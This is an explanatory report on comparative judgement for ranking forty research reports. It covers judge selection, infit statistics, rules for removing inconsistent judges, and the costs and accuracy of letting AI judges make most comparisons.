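Hwang and colleagues recommend choosing judges to suit the purpose of the evaluation. People who know the field broadly may be better for predicting what general users will like, while judging a report's detailed claims requires specialists. In one of their rounds, experts sorted the questions into those within, near and outside their own area, and the researchers discarded those outside it. A developer with many prompts can do the same before assigning pairs. For forty reports on heat pumps, at least some judges should be able to read a building energy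 study.

People without special expertise can produce a reliable scale. The Louvain tutorial describes crowdsourced judges whose essay scores were about as reliable as linguists' scores, though the crowdsourced judges needed 28 comparisons per essay instead of 24. The 17% increase in comparisons could be worth paying for if these judges are much cheaper. But they were assessing the quality of written English, which is visible on the page.

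Collecting more than an overall preference takes a lot of time. When Hwang and colleagues also had experts assess relevance, coverage and citations, the time for three reports rose to 90 minutes. At that rate, the 133 rankings would take about 200 hours. It would be faster to collect overall preferences from everyone and have specialists check the citations in each of the forty reports once.

### What infit measures

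Infit measures how far a judge's choices depart from what the model expects. After fitting the scores, the software calculates the chance $p$ that the first report in each pair would win. It records the judge's choice $x$ as 1 if the first report won and 0 if it lost. Infit compares the squared surprises with their expected size:

$$\text{infit} = \frac{\sum (x-p)^2}{\sum p(1-p)}$$

A judge scores close to 1 if their choices vary about as much as the model predicts. For example, suppose a judge compares 25 pairs, and the favourite in each has a 75% chance of being chosen. Choosing the favourite 19 times gives an infit of 0.97, and choosing it 15 times gives 1.40.

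No More Marking's *Judge Infit* advises waiting until a judge has made at least 20 decisions before relying on their infit statistic, which is one reason to give each judge 25. The company treats an infit of about 1.29 as a sign of inconsistency for secondary school essays once a judge has made more than 20 decisions. The figure is 1.74 for shorter primary school texts, where more judges take part.

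Thresholds like these don't carry over to closely matched reports, because when either report could easily be preferred, no choice is very surprising. A judge who clicks at random would have an expected infit of about 3.2 when the quality spread is 2 logits, 1.75 when it is 1 logit, and only 1.2 when it is 0.5 logits. In the last case, even a judge who reads nothing would typically pass the 1.29 test.

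### When to remove a judge

The best judge on the panel can also have a high infit. Suppose nine of ten judges prefer the confident heat pump report, and the model gives it a 90% chance of being chosen. The judge who opened the study and chose the other report has a squared surprise of 0.81, compared with an expected value of 0.09. A judge who keeps finding errors that the others miss will therefore have a high infit, and removing this judge would make the scores look more consistent but be less accurate.

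*Is CJ a valid, reliable form of L2 writing assessment* therefore removed a judge only for showing at least two of three signs:

- infit at least two standard deviations above the average
- an average of less than 20 seconds per comparison
- choosing the left-hand text at most 10% or at least 90% of the time

The researchers set this rule before collecting any data, and it removed one judge in each of their two studies.

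The 20-second minimum is too short for long work. At 250 words a minute, a judge can read about 83 words in that time, which is a small part of two 570-word essays and almost nothing of two 3,000-word reports. Raising the minimum in proportion to length gives only about 105 seconds, so a judge could read a page and still pass. A better minimum is based on the time needed to read both reports, which is 15 minutes even at a fast 400 words a minute. It should apply only the first time a judge sees the reports, since later comparisons can reasonably be much quicker.

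The side rule is meaningful only if each judge makes enough comparisons. Judges in the Louvain studies made between five and ten. If texts are placed randomly, a careful judge has about a 6% chance of choosing the same side in all five comparisons, and about a 2% chance of choosing one side at least nine times out of ten. With 25 comparisons, the chance of choosing one side at least 90% of the time is negligible.

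Jones and Davies call the cut-off of two standard deviations arbitrary and found that removing one misfitting judge can cause others to misfit. They suggest recalculating the scores without the judge and correlating them with the originals. The Louvain tutorial treats a low correlation as grounds for removal, but a low correlation shows only that the judge affected the scores. To find out whether the judge was careless or perceptive, someone has to check the judge's most surprising choices against the reports and their sources.

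### Letting AI judges make most of the comparisons

No More Marking recommends that AI make 90% of the comparisons and teachers 10%. For a class of thirty essays, that cuts the teacher's comparisons from 300 to 30, which take about 15 minutes. Each essay still gets two human comparisons alongside 18 by AI. For the forty reports, the same split would leave people with 40 comparisons and cut their time from 107 hours to about 11.

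The company's own figures support this division for school essays. No More Marking's *What is Comparative Judgement and why does it work?* reports that AI judges agree with people about 80% of the time, while people agree with each other about 85% of the time. Schools Week reported that AI agreed with 81% of 3,640 human decisions in one of the company's trials. For history essays, where subject knowledge matters more, No More Marking's *Updates from our AI assessment projects* reports 77% agreement.

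The company also reports that human error, usually bias about handwriting, caused every large disagreement it had examined by then. AI judges lose that advantage with typed reports, where confident prose can sway both them and people.

Independent evidence is more mixed. On long research reports, the automatic score in Hwang and colleagues' study matched experts' preferences 51.6% of the time, nearly as often as the experts agreed with each other (55.0%). That similarity means little because the experts agreed so seldom. When both experts gave the same verdict on a pair, the score matched them 62.4% of the time.

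*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) explains that an overall figure can overstate how well an AI judge performs, because when people disagree about an item, the AI judge can easily appear better than a person at matching the combined label. The paper therefore groups items by how much people agreed and compares the AI judge with a person left out of the panel. On three software benchmarks, the best AI judges from the original studies scored below that person overall. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 brought no consistent improvement.

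AI judges can also be extremely consistent without applying the same standards as experts. RM Compare's *Beyond the Black Box* summarises Alzarahni and colleagues' 2026 study of 90 Arabic essays. GPT-4o, now an old model, had an SSR of 0.98, compared with 0.83 for experts and 0.79 for crowdsourced workers. Its scores had a correlation of 0.67 with the experts' scores, and the crowdsourced workers' had a correlation of 0.68. The workers' scores contained more random error, which lowers correlations, so their standards were probably closer to the experts' than GPT-4o's were.

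### How much an AI judge can save

A developer can have an AI judge every pair and people judge a random share, then use the differences between their choices on that share to correct the AI's overall result. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) shows that the best share for people to judge depends on the relative cost of human and AI judgements and on how large the AI's errors are.

For example, assume an expert comparison costs $8, an AI comparison costs 10 cents, and the two models are about equally good. The table shows the best division for estimating how often people prefer one of them, using the simplest form of this correction.

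| AI agrees with people | Share people should judge | Saving over people alone |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 100% | None |
| 80% | 22% | 11% |
| 85% | 14% | 29% |
| 90% | 9% | 48% |

The savings are far smaller than 90%, even though the AI is 80 times cheaper. When the AI disagrees with people one time in five, measuring the correction takes nearly as many human choices as measuring the win rate directly. No More Marking saves more because it counts each AI choice as equal to a teacher's.

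It is more cautious to use AI only for the starting scores. De Vrindt and colleagues describe a simulation in which a model trained on earlier essays predicted the quality of new ones, and judges' choices then updated the predictions. This cut the number of judgements needed for a reliability of 0.70 by 15% to 41%. Human choices can gradually correct a bad prediction, but much of the error will remain if each report gets few comparisons.

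Before relying on an AI judge, a developer can test whether it can adequately replace the people on the panel. *AltRA-Test* (2026) provides a test for when each person judges only a few items. In its simulations, panels of three people used annotations most efficiently, and tasks with only two possible answers needed more items. Forty human comparisons are unlikely to be enough, because if the AI matched 32 of them, the 95% interval for its agreement rate would run from about 65% to 90%.

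Infit becomes misleading in a panel of human and AI judges, as No More Marking warns, because the scores mostly reflect the AI's choices. Calculating separate scores from the human and AI choices is safer, with a specialist examining the reports on which the scores differ most. The specialist should also check a few randomly chosen reports on which people and AI agree, since checking only the disagreements would miss errors they share.
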